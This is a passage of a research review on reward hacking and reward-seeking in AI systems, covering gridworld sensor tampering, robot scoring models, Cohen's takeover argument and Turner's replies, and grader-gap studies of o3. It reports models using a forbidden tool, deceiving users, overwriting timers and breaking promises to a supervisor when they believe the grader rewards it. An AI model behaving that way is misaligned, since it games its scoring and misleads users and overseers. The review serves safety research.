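They tested the method on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to answer questions by searching for information, but could also use a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Before training, they used this tool in under 1% of cases. When training rewarded only correct answers, they used it in at least 99.7%. With the monitor, the rate was 0.0%, and the models answered 38% to 47% of the questions correctly without the tool, compared with 16% to 33% before training.

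A monitor that didn't learn was less reliable. Two of the three models still used the forbidden tool at a rate of 99.7% or more after training against a fixed monitor that only judged whether the behaviour was deceptive. The monitor has to quote the behaviour it flags and the evidence against it, and the verifier uses a simple text search to confirm that both quotations are in the record. Without this search, the verifier's error rose to about twice the permitted limit, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time.

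In another task, the agent played a professional who had done something wrong, and a user asked for an explanation. Before training, the models deceived the user in 69% to 88% of cases. Training with the monitor reduced this to between 6% and 9%, but rewarding the models without a monitor did not always increase deception. For the largest model, the rate fell from 69% to 31% without one. The question-answering task therefore gives much clearer evidence that a partial view teaches agents to cheat.

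Programs and reward models supplied all the rewards during training, so no person judged the agents. In the role-play, the reward model received the full record, including the agent's private notes about what it had done. Li and colleagues attribute its mistakes to limited capacity, so it resembled the evaluators who ran out of time more than a person who sees only a log. A monitor can help in both situations, but the penalty still depends on what is in the record. If an agent could alter the record, as it can discard error messages, honest and dishonest runs might again look the same.

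## Experiments with systems optimised for what is seen

To catch a system that makes bad work look good, researchers need to know what really happened. They therefore often use simulated worlds, where they can calculate one score from what the system or a camera observes and another from the actual state of the world. If training raises only the first score, they can tell when the two began to diverge.

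### A garden with a bucket in it

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes several small worlds, each a grid of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, the agent has to keep tomato plants watered by walking onto their squares. At every step, each watered plant has a small chance of drying out (3% in the paper, 5% in the published code). The agent's reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered to it. A second score, which the agent never receives, depends on how many actually are watered.

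One square contains a bucket. Entering that square works like putting the bucket over the agent's head. The agent can no longer see any dry tomatoes, so it takes them all to be watered, even though the plants are still drying out.

In DeepMind's published code, *ai_safety_gridworlds*, the garden has 13 plants, and each one that looks watered adds 0.02 to the reward per step, so a fully watered garden yields 0.26. While the agent stands on the bucket square, the program draws a watered tomato on all 28 squares of the garden floor, including 15 where nothing grows, and the reward is 0.56. The agent can never get that much by watering plants, just as honest work in the workshop could not match the synthetic feed of 10,000 clips.

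This false image is easy to recognise because it shows tomatoes on bare floor and the agent on the bucket square, a combination that never appears when the agent's view is accurate. A designer who knew about the bucket could therefore have given that image a score of zero without also penalising a good state. The failure comes from a scoring rule whose designer, as Leike and colleagues tell the story, had not planned for a bucket.

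Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to collect a high reward by altering what they saw, and both did badly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues identify this sensor tampering with the delusion box, but the box in their simulated garden has only one setting, and the agent has to stand in a particular place to use it.

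The result is weak evidence about the agents' goals. Each agent was a small neural network that had learned which moves lead to reward, and nothing in its training distinguished a bucket from a real improvement. Leike and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that the agent has no way to rule out that the square is an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters everything. They reply that designers want agents to follow the spirit of an objective, and that algorithms built only to maximise reward have no means of doing so.

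### Language models in the same garden

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao gave four language models the garden as a map made of letters. A watered tomato is a T, a dry one is a t, the bucket square is an O and the agent is an A. They told each model in the prompt that it was the A and could move up, down, left or right, but did not explain the other letters, state an objective or mention a reward. Each model also saw its last four observations and actions, again without rewards. Çağatan and Zhao withheld this information so that the models would explore the worlds as new ones rather than recall the safe behaviour from descriptions of a well-known test.

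Each model played 100 episodes of 50 steps. If the study kept the published code, each tomato counts for 0.02 per step, or 1 over a full episode, so each score is the average number of tomatoes that looked watered, or were watered, during an episode.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Estimated steps on the bucket square, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 18 to 24 |
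| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 13 to 19 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 7 to 14 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

On average, GPT-5-mini saw more watered tomatoes than the garden has plants, but only 3.41 were actually watered. An agent that never watered anything would score about 2.8, because 8 of the plants start out watered and take time to dry. GPT-5-mini therefore did very little to keep the tomatoes watered.

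The last column of the table is an estimate, because the appendix lists the scores for each random seed but not how often the models visited the bucket square. In the published code, the observed and hidden rewards differ only while the agent stands on that square, where every step adds 0.56 to the observed reward. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 9.85 higher than its hidden reward. If every tomato was dry whenever the model stood on the square, it needed 9.85/0.56, or about 18 steps, to produce this difference. If it earned all of its hidden reward there, it also earned its full observed reward of 13.26 there, which took 13.26/0.56, or about 24 steps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had the same observed and hidden reward on all five seeds, so it must have stayed off the square almost entirely.

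GPT-5-mini didn't end up at the bucket by chance. An agent moving at random among the garden's 29 squares, including the bucket, would in the long run spend one step in 29 on each, or fewer than two in 50. But GPT-5-mini didn't maximise its observed reward either, since it could have scored about 25 by walking straight to the bucket and staying there.

It also had no apparent reward to pursue. Çağatan and Zhao describe the difference between the scores as "consistent with exploiting the observation channel", but it is also consistent with misreading the map. A single O in a corner could be mistaken for an exit or a goal. One of the models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, made a similar mistake in another world, where a square marked I may switch the agent off. It took the I for an item to collect, moved onto the square, and concluded after being switched off that the item "must have been picked up".

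Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the models did badly only because nobody had told them the task. They used a boat race in which the agent is supposed to complete laps but can earn the same reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without that instruction, so Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the prompt is not the main problem. The instruction still improved the first model's score by 31 points, and they did not test an equivalent instruction in the garden.

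They also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four other worlds, but not on the garden. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth, reaching an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. In the garden experiment, three of the four models falsified what they saw. This is sensor tampering if judged by outcome, but the study provides no evidence that the models did it for the sake of the image. Finding out would require tests of what a model is aiming at.

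### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues used camera images in an experiment with a robot that had to open the middle drawer while the upper one was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed to open the middle drawer and pulled the upper one out more than 20 millimetres further. When the robot trained on Robometer's scores, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. When it trained on the simulator's record, only its success rate rose.

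Before trusting such a scoring model, a designer might check whether it scores successes higher than failures and whether the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. Among the robot's attempts before training, a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time.

That figure hides a large difference between two kinds of failure. Against a wrong-drawer failure, a success has the higher score only 54% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Against any other failure, the figure is 91%. Before training, 352 of the 424 failures were of the other kind, so they dominate the average:

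*0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85*

Robometer seems to recognise the action but not which drawer the instruction specifies. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to specify the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

RoboReward-8B, the scoring model that Lee and Wagenmaker trained for robot tasks, made the same mistake. Its average score was 0.95 for both successes and wrong-drawer failures, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. Training against it raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Robometer's developers recommend using their model differently, ending an attempt as soon as its estimated probability of success exceeds 60%. In a related set of attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures met this test, but only 73% of the successes did. Training with the recommended method again raised wrong-drawer failures, this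 time by 11.1 points.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real robot arm, without any further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Training in simulation | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The wrong-drawer rate after training on Robometer was 14.2 points higher than after training on the simulator's record. This figure is uncertain because there were so few trials (95% interval about 4 to 25 points), but the difference is in the same direction as in simulation.

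The robot produces an image that Robometer rates as correct but that has the wrong cause, and it does so without tampering with the sensors. It also doesn't conceal anything, unlike the simulated hand that only seemed to its human judges to have grasped an object.

The images contain enough information to tell the drawers apart. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 384 simulator-labelled attempts, using images from the robot's own two cameras. In a second version of the drawer task, the classifier scored a success higher than a wrong-drawer failure 86% of the time, compared with 37% for Robometer. Training against the classifier increased successes without increasing wrong-drawer failures.

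### Why a failure can grow along with success

It may seem odd that training makes a failure more common when successes score at least as well. Luo and colleagues explain it with a standard result about training that rewards a high score but penalises changes to the initial policy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Let τ be one attempt from start to finish, *r(τ)* its score, and π₀(τ) its probability under the initial policy. The policy with the best balance of score and penalty is then

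*π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β)*

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by a weight that grows with its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A small β means a small penalty for change, and so stronger optimisation.

The drawer task provides numbers for an example. Out of 100 attempts, the initial policy opens the middle drawer in about 17, opens only the upper one in about 14, and fails in some other way in about 69. Robometer's average score is 0.64 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. Its average over all attempts is 0.32, so the third group averages about 0.18. For simplicity, the example assumes that every attempt gets its group's average score and that β is 0.5.

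| Outcome | Attempts before | Score | Weight, e^(score/0.5) | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17 | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29 |
| Opens only the upper drawer | 14 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23 |
| Fails in another way | 69 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 48 |

The last column comes from multiplying the attempts in each row by their weight, which gives 61, 47 and 99, and dividing by the total of 207. Wrong-drawer attempts increase by nine even though they score slightly less than right-drawer attempts, because most of the other attempts score far less than either. In the actual experiment, success rose to about 27% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%.

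When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than the average of the attempts it competes with, which in the drawer task means all attempts. Luo and colleagues saw this in the second version of the task by comparing the same starting situations before and after training. Over five training runs, attempts that had failed in some other way became successes in 302 cases and wrong-drawer failures in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

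Stronger optimisation doesn't remove the problem quickly. With β at 0.05 in the example, the other failures practically disappear, but 31 attempts in 100 still open the wrong drawer. In reality, scores also vary within each group, and under strong optimisation the highest scores matter most. Of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores in the second version of the task, 13 were wrong-drawer failures. When Luo and colleagues used a simpler kind of training that could concentrate on the best-scoring behaviour, wrong-drawer failures took over in some runs and success fell. That drop would have alerted a designer, but under weaker optimisation success rises and nothing seems wrong.

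The formula is only approximate for the main experiments, which trained the whole network that generates the robot's movements. This training can produce behaviour the initial policy never showed, and multiplying existing probabilities can't account for that.

### Predicting the failure in advance

The rule needs only attempts by the initial policy, so one can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, putting a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube lay nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position. A robot that stacked the wrong cube would usually have stacked the right one if the cubes had been swapped, so here the wrong stacks compete with the correct stacks rather than with all other attempts.

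Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would become more common if the second position held a cube of nearly the same red. In this arrangement, correct stacks averaged a score of 0.55 and wrong stacks 0.67. After training, the share of attempts with a wrong stack rose from 20% to 69%. Training on the simulator's true signal eliminated wrong stacks.

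They predicted that wrong stacks would not increase in two other arrangements, and they were right about both. In one, the two cubes swapped places. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success rose to 88%. In the other, the correct cube was back in the first position, but the training used both a nearly red and a blue cube as the wrong one. Robometer distinguished blue from red better than nearly red from red, and since the policy chose one position for both cases, the pooled scores favoured the correct cube. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 84%.

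The 88% looks less impressive next to the 69%, because the same scoring model trained the robot in both cases and only the cube in the position that Robometer favours was different. A designer who tested only the successful arrangement would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

As a routine check, the method requires between 120 and 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The outcomes also need labels, which a simulator can produce automatically and a person can add for a real robot by watching the videos. The check was right in all nine of the main studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues had made the prediction before training. It only works if the designer has thought of the wrong outcome, since otherwise nobody would label it.

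### Changing the image before scoring it

Luo and colleagues also found a way to correct the reward without labels. After each attempt, they copy the state of the simulator and put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started. They then render the frames again and score them with the same Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position. These attempts' average score falls from 0.61 to 0.19, which is below the new overall average of 0.27, so the rule predicts that they will not become more common.

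Training confirmed this. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, close to the results for the simulator's record. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot no longer stacked the wrong cube, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, 10.8% of trials were wrong-drawer failures, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on the original images.

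Two controls show that the improvement comes from putting the objects back. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything did not help. In the drawer task, setting the score to zero whenever an unnamed object had moved failed because the robot often nudges the other drawers while opening the right one.

The corrected score is no longer strictly a perceptual objective. The scoring rule is the same, but the image it receives comes from a state that never occurred, and computing that state requires access to the true one. The correction also deliberately gives the same score to two states that differ only in the position of the upper drawer. The designer wants this for the task, but it means the robot no longer loses anything by leaving the upper drawer open. In practice, the robot opened the upper drawer, with or without the middle one, only 4.7 points more often after training,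 compared with 15.7 points with the uncorrected score.

A real camera can't show a room with selected objects put back, so the training has to happen in simulation. The method also wouldn't help against a robot that covered the lens with a picture of an open drawer, unless the designer counted the picture among the objects to put back.

### A button that satisfies every need

In the garden and drawer tasks, people had designed the reward or trained a model to supply it. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, asked whether an automatic search could find rewards that hold up better against an exploit. The study follows an experiment described above, in which agents kept using an action that reset their internal needs and often failed to learn their task.

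The new agents also have internal needs, and each need corresponds to something the agent can do: see a new view, pick up an object, drop one, or change a door or box. Each need *h* lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5, and falls when the corresponding event happens. Some needs also grow back over time. The agent's total drive is

*V = Σ w h²*

where *w* is the weight of each need. Whenever the drive falls, the agent receives the difference as a reward, in addition to the reward for completing the task. In the version that the search selected, the first time an agent picks up an object the need falls from 0.5 to 0. With a weight of 0.632, this earns 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16.

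The search tried 240 combinations of weights and other settings and judged each by how well agents learned two tasks with it. With the selected reward, all 20 training runs solved a task in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, compared with 8 of 20 with the task reward alone. The selected reward also helped on a task that was not used in the search.

Metoyer then trained new agents on the key-and-door task and gave them a reset action that sets all needs to zero. An agent that uses it at the first step receives the whole initial drive of 0.64 without touching the key. Because this number is positive, Metoyer predicted before running the test that learning would collapse. The average success rate over all of training fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it. Only 4 of 20 runs solved the task.

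The agents gained very little in return. They received an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs with the reset and 0.592 without it. The total can't exceed 0.64 in either case, because an agent that resets its needs again is rewarded only for what has grown back. An agent could have used the reset once and then gone for the door, collecting both rewards. As in the earlier experiment, the problem seems to have been more that the shortcut disrupted learning than that it offered more reward than the task.

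Metoyer had decided in advance to call the result "wireheading-like" if performance was clearly lower than with the task reward alone and the agents used the reset more than once per episode late in training. Both conditions were met, but Metoyer considers the second too weak, because an agent that keeps failing has long episodes, in which even random behaviour would include many resets. In the last tenth of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing among its seven actions at random.

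The behaviour of the agents with the reset also remained close to random. Metoyer measured this with entropy, which is 1.946 for an agent that chooses among seven actions with equal probability and zero for one whose choices are fully predictable. At the end of training, entropy was 1.516 for the agents with the reset and 0.387 for those without. The performance comparison with the task reward alone is informal, because it used different random seeds and was not planned in advance. Metoyer therefore treats the fall from 0.829 to 0.136, rather than the label, as the main evidence.

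Using the reset counts as tampering with the input to the reward function, in Everitt and colleagues' terms. Unlike putting a photograph over a lens, it changes only the internal counters and leaves the agent's view of the grid accurate. The experiment shows that having such a shortcut available can ruin learning, but it does not show that the agents had adopted tampering as a strategy.

The search gave no protection because none of its 240 candidates had been tested with a working reset action. Like the paint in the room of blue blocks, the reset gave agents a new way to score without changing how the reward was calculated. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for the search. This would have helped here, but not in the tomato garden, where the designer had not foreseen the bucket.

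## Whether training produces a system that wants the observation

The agents that stood under the bucket in the tomato garden and the robot that opened the wrong drawer raised a score for images, but their behaviour doesn't show what, if anything, they were aiming at. Similarly, training the workshop arm on the image count doesn't settle whether it will pursue the count or the clips themselves.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a very capable agent would pursue something like the count, because it would work out where its reward comes from. Turner argues that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming what the system wants. For several years the dispute was mostly theoretical, but in 2026 researchers began to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the program that scores it.

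### A box that displays how good the world is

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) sets aside the problem of measuring what people want by positing a magic box that displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and an agent receives the number as its reward. Nobody can write down a complete model of the real world for the agent, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the number.

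In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two models of the reward that fit everything such an agent has seen:

- **The distal model**: the reward is the number that the box displays.
- **The proximal model**: the reward is the number that the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent's own computation and "proximal" means close to it. The designers hope the agent will adopt the distal model, but if nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the number on the box has always matched the number the camera reads, so the data fit both models equally well.

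The agent can settle the matter by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment of this kind could vindicate the distal model instead, because the program reads whatever the camera sees. (Tampering with the wire behind the camera could refute the proximal model too, but only in favour of a model still closer to the agent.)

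An agent may have reason to run the test even if it thinks the proximal model unlikely. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, and the agent spends one step holding up a card that reads 1. If the reward follows the camera, the agent gets 1 for that step and for every later one, a gain of 0.2 per step. If the reward follows the box, the agent gets, say, 0.1 for the step it wasted and then goes back to work, so it has lost 0.7. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the proximal model and *N* the number of steps it cares about. The test pays if

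*0.2pN > 0.7(1 − p)*

An agent that considers the two models equally likely should run the test if it looks at least 4 steps ahead. If it gives the proximal model only a 1% probability, it should still run it if it looks at least 347 steps ahead. The calculation ignores the risk that someone notices the card and switches the agent off. A clever agent would look for a less conspicuous test to reduce that risk.

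Once the agent has adopted the proximal model, its best plan is to control what the camera sees. Cohen expects an agent with long-term plans to take over the world, because people would otherwise stop it. Even an agent almost certain of getting the maximum reward for a million years would do whatever made it slightly more certain, such as preparing for a comet.

The interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the correction also has to reach the agent, for example through a button that a person presses. The data then fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera records unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen thought that enough such complications might make the proximal model too unwieldy for the agent to consider, and wanted people to study the idea.

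### The assumptions and where they might fail

The argument rests on six assumptions. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen's essay for a prize competition, estimates how likely each is to fail for extremely advanced agents whose developers do not try to avoid it. The estimates are deliberately optimistic, so if anything they overstate the chances of failure.

| Assumption | How it might fail | Cohen's estimate |
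|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It does well without considering where reward comes from | 10% chance of failing for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It is very cautious, or its training keeps it close to human behaviour | 40% chance for at least 40% |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model | It has only ever dealt with a small artificial world | 25% chance for at least 35% |
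| 4. It can test the two models cheaply | It cares only about the near future, or no longer learns | 30% chance for at least 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument can rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | A sealed room confines the agent and its operator | 15% chance for at least 10% |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win | People keep control of resources and infrastructure | 5% chance for at least 1% |

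Cohen gives a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption. Assumptions 5 and 6 concern whether the agent could seize control of its reward despite human resistance. They greatly affect how dangerous the agent is, but an agent that met only the first four could still prefer a photograph to a tray of clips.

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends heavily on the setting. For a program that has only ever played chess, "winning brings reward" is a short and sufficient explanation. The alternative, the proximal model, has to include a planet, a computer that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records the result. Even a rational agent would not spend time testing such an elaborate idea, which would be hard to test through chess moves. But an agent that already needs a detailed understanding of cameras and computers for its work can represent the proximal model with little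 added complexity. The assumption might or might not hold for the workshop arm, depending on how much the arm has to know about its camera to do its job.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, introduces an agent that violates assumption 2. The agent judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. In the example with the card, tampering is worth only 0.1 per step under the distal model, while honest work is worth 0.8 under both models. The agent therefore keeps working and never finds out which model is true. This works only if the agent is cautious enough to keep the distal model among those it consults. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such an agent by accident.

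### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Turner's 2022 essay starts from how reward changes a network during training. In policy-gradient methods, the essay's main focus, a high reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, even if the network has no representation of the reward.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The network is presumably keeping track of rubbish and bins at those moments, so the reward strengthens that processing. Later the AI works out that it could press the button itself. It can also foresee that this would strengthen button-pressing and make it less inclined to deal with rubbish. If it has come to care about putting rubbish in bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone. An arm that cares about clips would reason the same way about a photograph that earns reward.

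Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not favour systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours heading for red objects as much as it favours wanting reward. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes without making this their overriding aim. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that they require a kind of exploration that real agents don't do, since an agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

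Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its reward channel. He and Cohen therefore disagree partly about which kind of agent developers will build. Cohen's agent predicts how its actions affect its reward and picks those with the highest predicted reward. Turner's is a network that acts on the tendencies reward has strengthened during training. It may also plan, but not necessarily to get reward.

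### Does competence require an interest in reward?

Cohen argues that the second kind of agent turns into the first if it becomes good enough at a wide range of tasks. For example, an agent might face one unfamiliar video game after another and play each 50 times. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds finding out what earns reward and the remaining rounds doing that. An agent that does well in all such games must therefore deliberately try to get reward, at least while it is playing. Cohen argues that once the agent has found that this strategy works in games, it would also consider the strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too.

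The games show that a capable agent must be able to treat reward as evidence about what to do, but they are weaker evidence that it will want reward in other settings. A commenter on Cohen's essay compared the agent to a monk who understands that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. An agent might likewise pursue a high score in a game because it likes winning, without wanting reward in general.

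Cohen replied that such deeper motives make no difference to the analysis. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, one could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in. Similarly, one can predict what an agent will do to maximise reward without knowing why it wants to. This is a fair answer as long as the agent is trying to maximise reward, but its deeper motives determine when it stops trying. For example, an agent that likes to win may not want a falsified score.

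The two sides also disagree about what human behaviour implies for AI. Cohen thinks Turner's view is appealing because people mostly don't pursue their brain's reward signal for its own sake, but objects that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Sexual attraction, for example, often appears before any experience that could have rewarded it. The commenter replied that Cohen had misread Turner's underlying theory, which allows for innate reward circuits and learning by prediction. Whichever of them is right, people show that a learner with a reward system can care mostly about things other than reward, but their evolved instincts make them an uncertain guide to neural networks.

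### What Turner maintained and conceded in 2025

By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test results directly into a program. Many people asked Turner whether this showed that reward was the goal after all. In December 2025, Turner replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to satisfy the scoring rule. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, and would rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. Turner held that almost all the cases people had seen were specification gaming.

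As evidence, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged the language model Claude to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was plainly broken. This is good evidence that a model that has learned to exploit flaws does not automatically rewrite its reward. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a model could want reward but not notice the opportunity, or hold back because it expects to be caught.

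The count also leaves out tampering that doesn't touch the reward function. In a discussion of Turner's reply, one reader mentioned an AI that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another commenter thought the timer was an input to the reward function, not part of it, which would make this the same kind of tampering as the arm sliding a photograph under the camera lens.

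Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the part of reward hacking that involves tampering with the observation channel. They explain that where the system interferes matters because it changes the remedy. If a reward function works as designed but captures the wrong thing, the designer needs a better specification. But a better specification doesn't help against an agent that can falsify the timer. In that case, the designer needs a system in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

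Turner conceded several points in the same reply. In the 2022 essay, Turner had argued that a desire for reward would have to form early in training, before a system knew what reward was. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen. That text also includes claims that clever AIs always seek reward, and the models may come to behave that way. Turner had also come to think it would be fairly easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. Turner considered reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce it spontaneously.

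The published version of this prediction would fail if a credible study showed a system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, with no instructions or examples that teach it to maximise reward.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

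A second prediction would fail only if the first did and there was evidence that the system hadn't learned the behaviour from texts about misbehaving AI. Repeating the result with a model trained on no text about AI could provide that evidence.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner also noted that nobody had a reliable way to tell why a model acts as it does. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may want reward, or may mean only that it should do the job well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues approached the problem by changing a model's beliefs and watching whether its behaviour changed with them.

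Reward-seeking has been defined as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be the program that scores the model in training, an evaluator in a test, or a monitor during deployment. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding further modification.

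Simply telling a model what its grader likes doesn't work well, because the model may suspect a test. In one example, a model said it should follow the users' preference because that was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, which treated an invented fact as true. They trained the model on these documents so that it would absorb the fact as background knowledge. The documents described what various parties prefer but not how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't copy a described behaviour.

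A single invented fact is not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it to please the grader, or because it infers that users like it too. The method therefore sets two parties against each other and uses two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

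*grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them*

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap close to zero. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each trained to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. The model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed. On three other sets of tasks, the method did less well with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader.

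They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, though the growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or against an invented EU law. Training therefore seems to have increased the model's attention to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

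### Promises that depend on the grader

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty in its place. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

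| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke promises at about the same rate before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The rate fell to 9% when the model came to believe that the grader valued honesty, even though the same documents said that its developers wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

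The model's honesty depended on a belief about how it was being scored, so a developer who saw only the 9% might wrongly conclude that the model had become honest. The result also fits the concern behind the magic box, because a model that behaves well only to satisfy the grader has no reason to keep doing so when the grader's standards change.

Højmark and colleagues found that the growing difference was not explained by later versions absorbing the documents better, or by their reasoning for longer and so recalling the documents more often. However, they could not rule out every unintended difference between the documents. Their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, and the versions of o3 they used were not the one OpenAI released to the public.

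Evidence from inside other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, which is consistent with Turner's later concession but doesn't show that reward is the model's ultimate aim.

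### Reward hackers that were otherwise well behaved

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained in environments that rewarded cheating. The first was based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its grader gap on list comprehensions, averaged over three rival parties, was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The second was based on Kimi K2.5, another open model, and its gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that the difference between the two models matches Redwood's view of how thoroughly each had learned to cheat.

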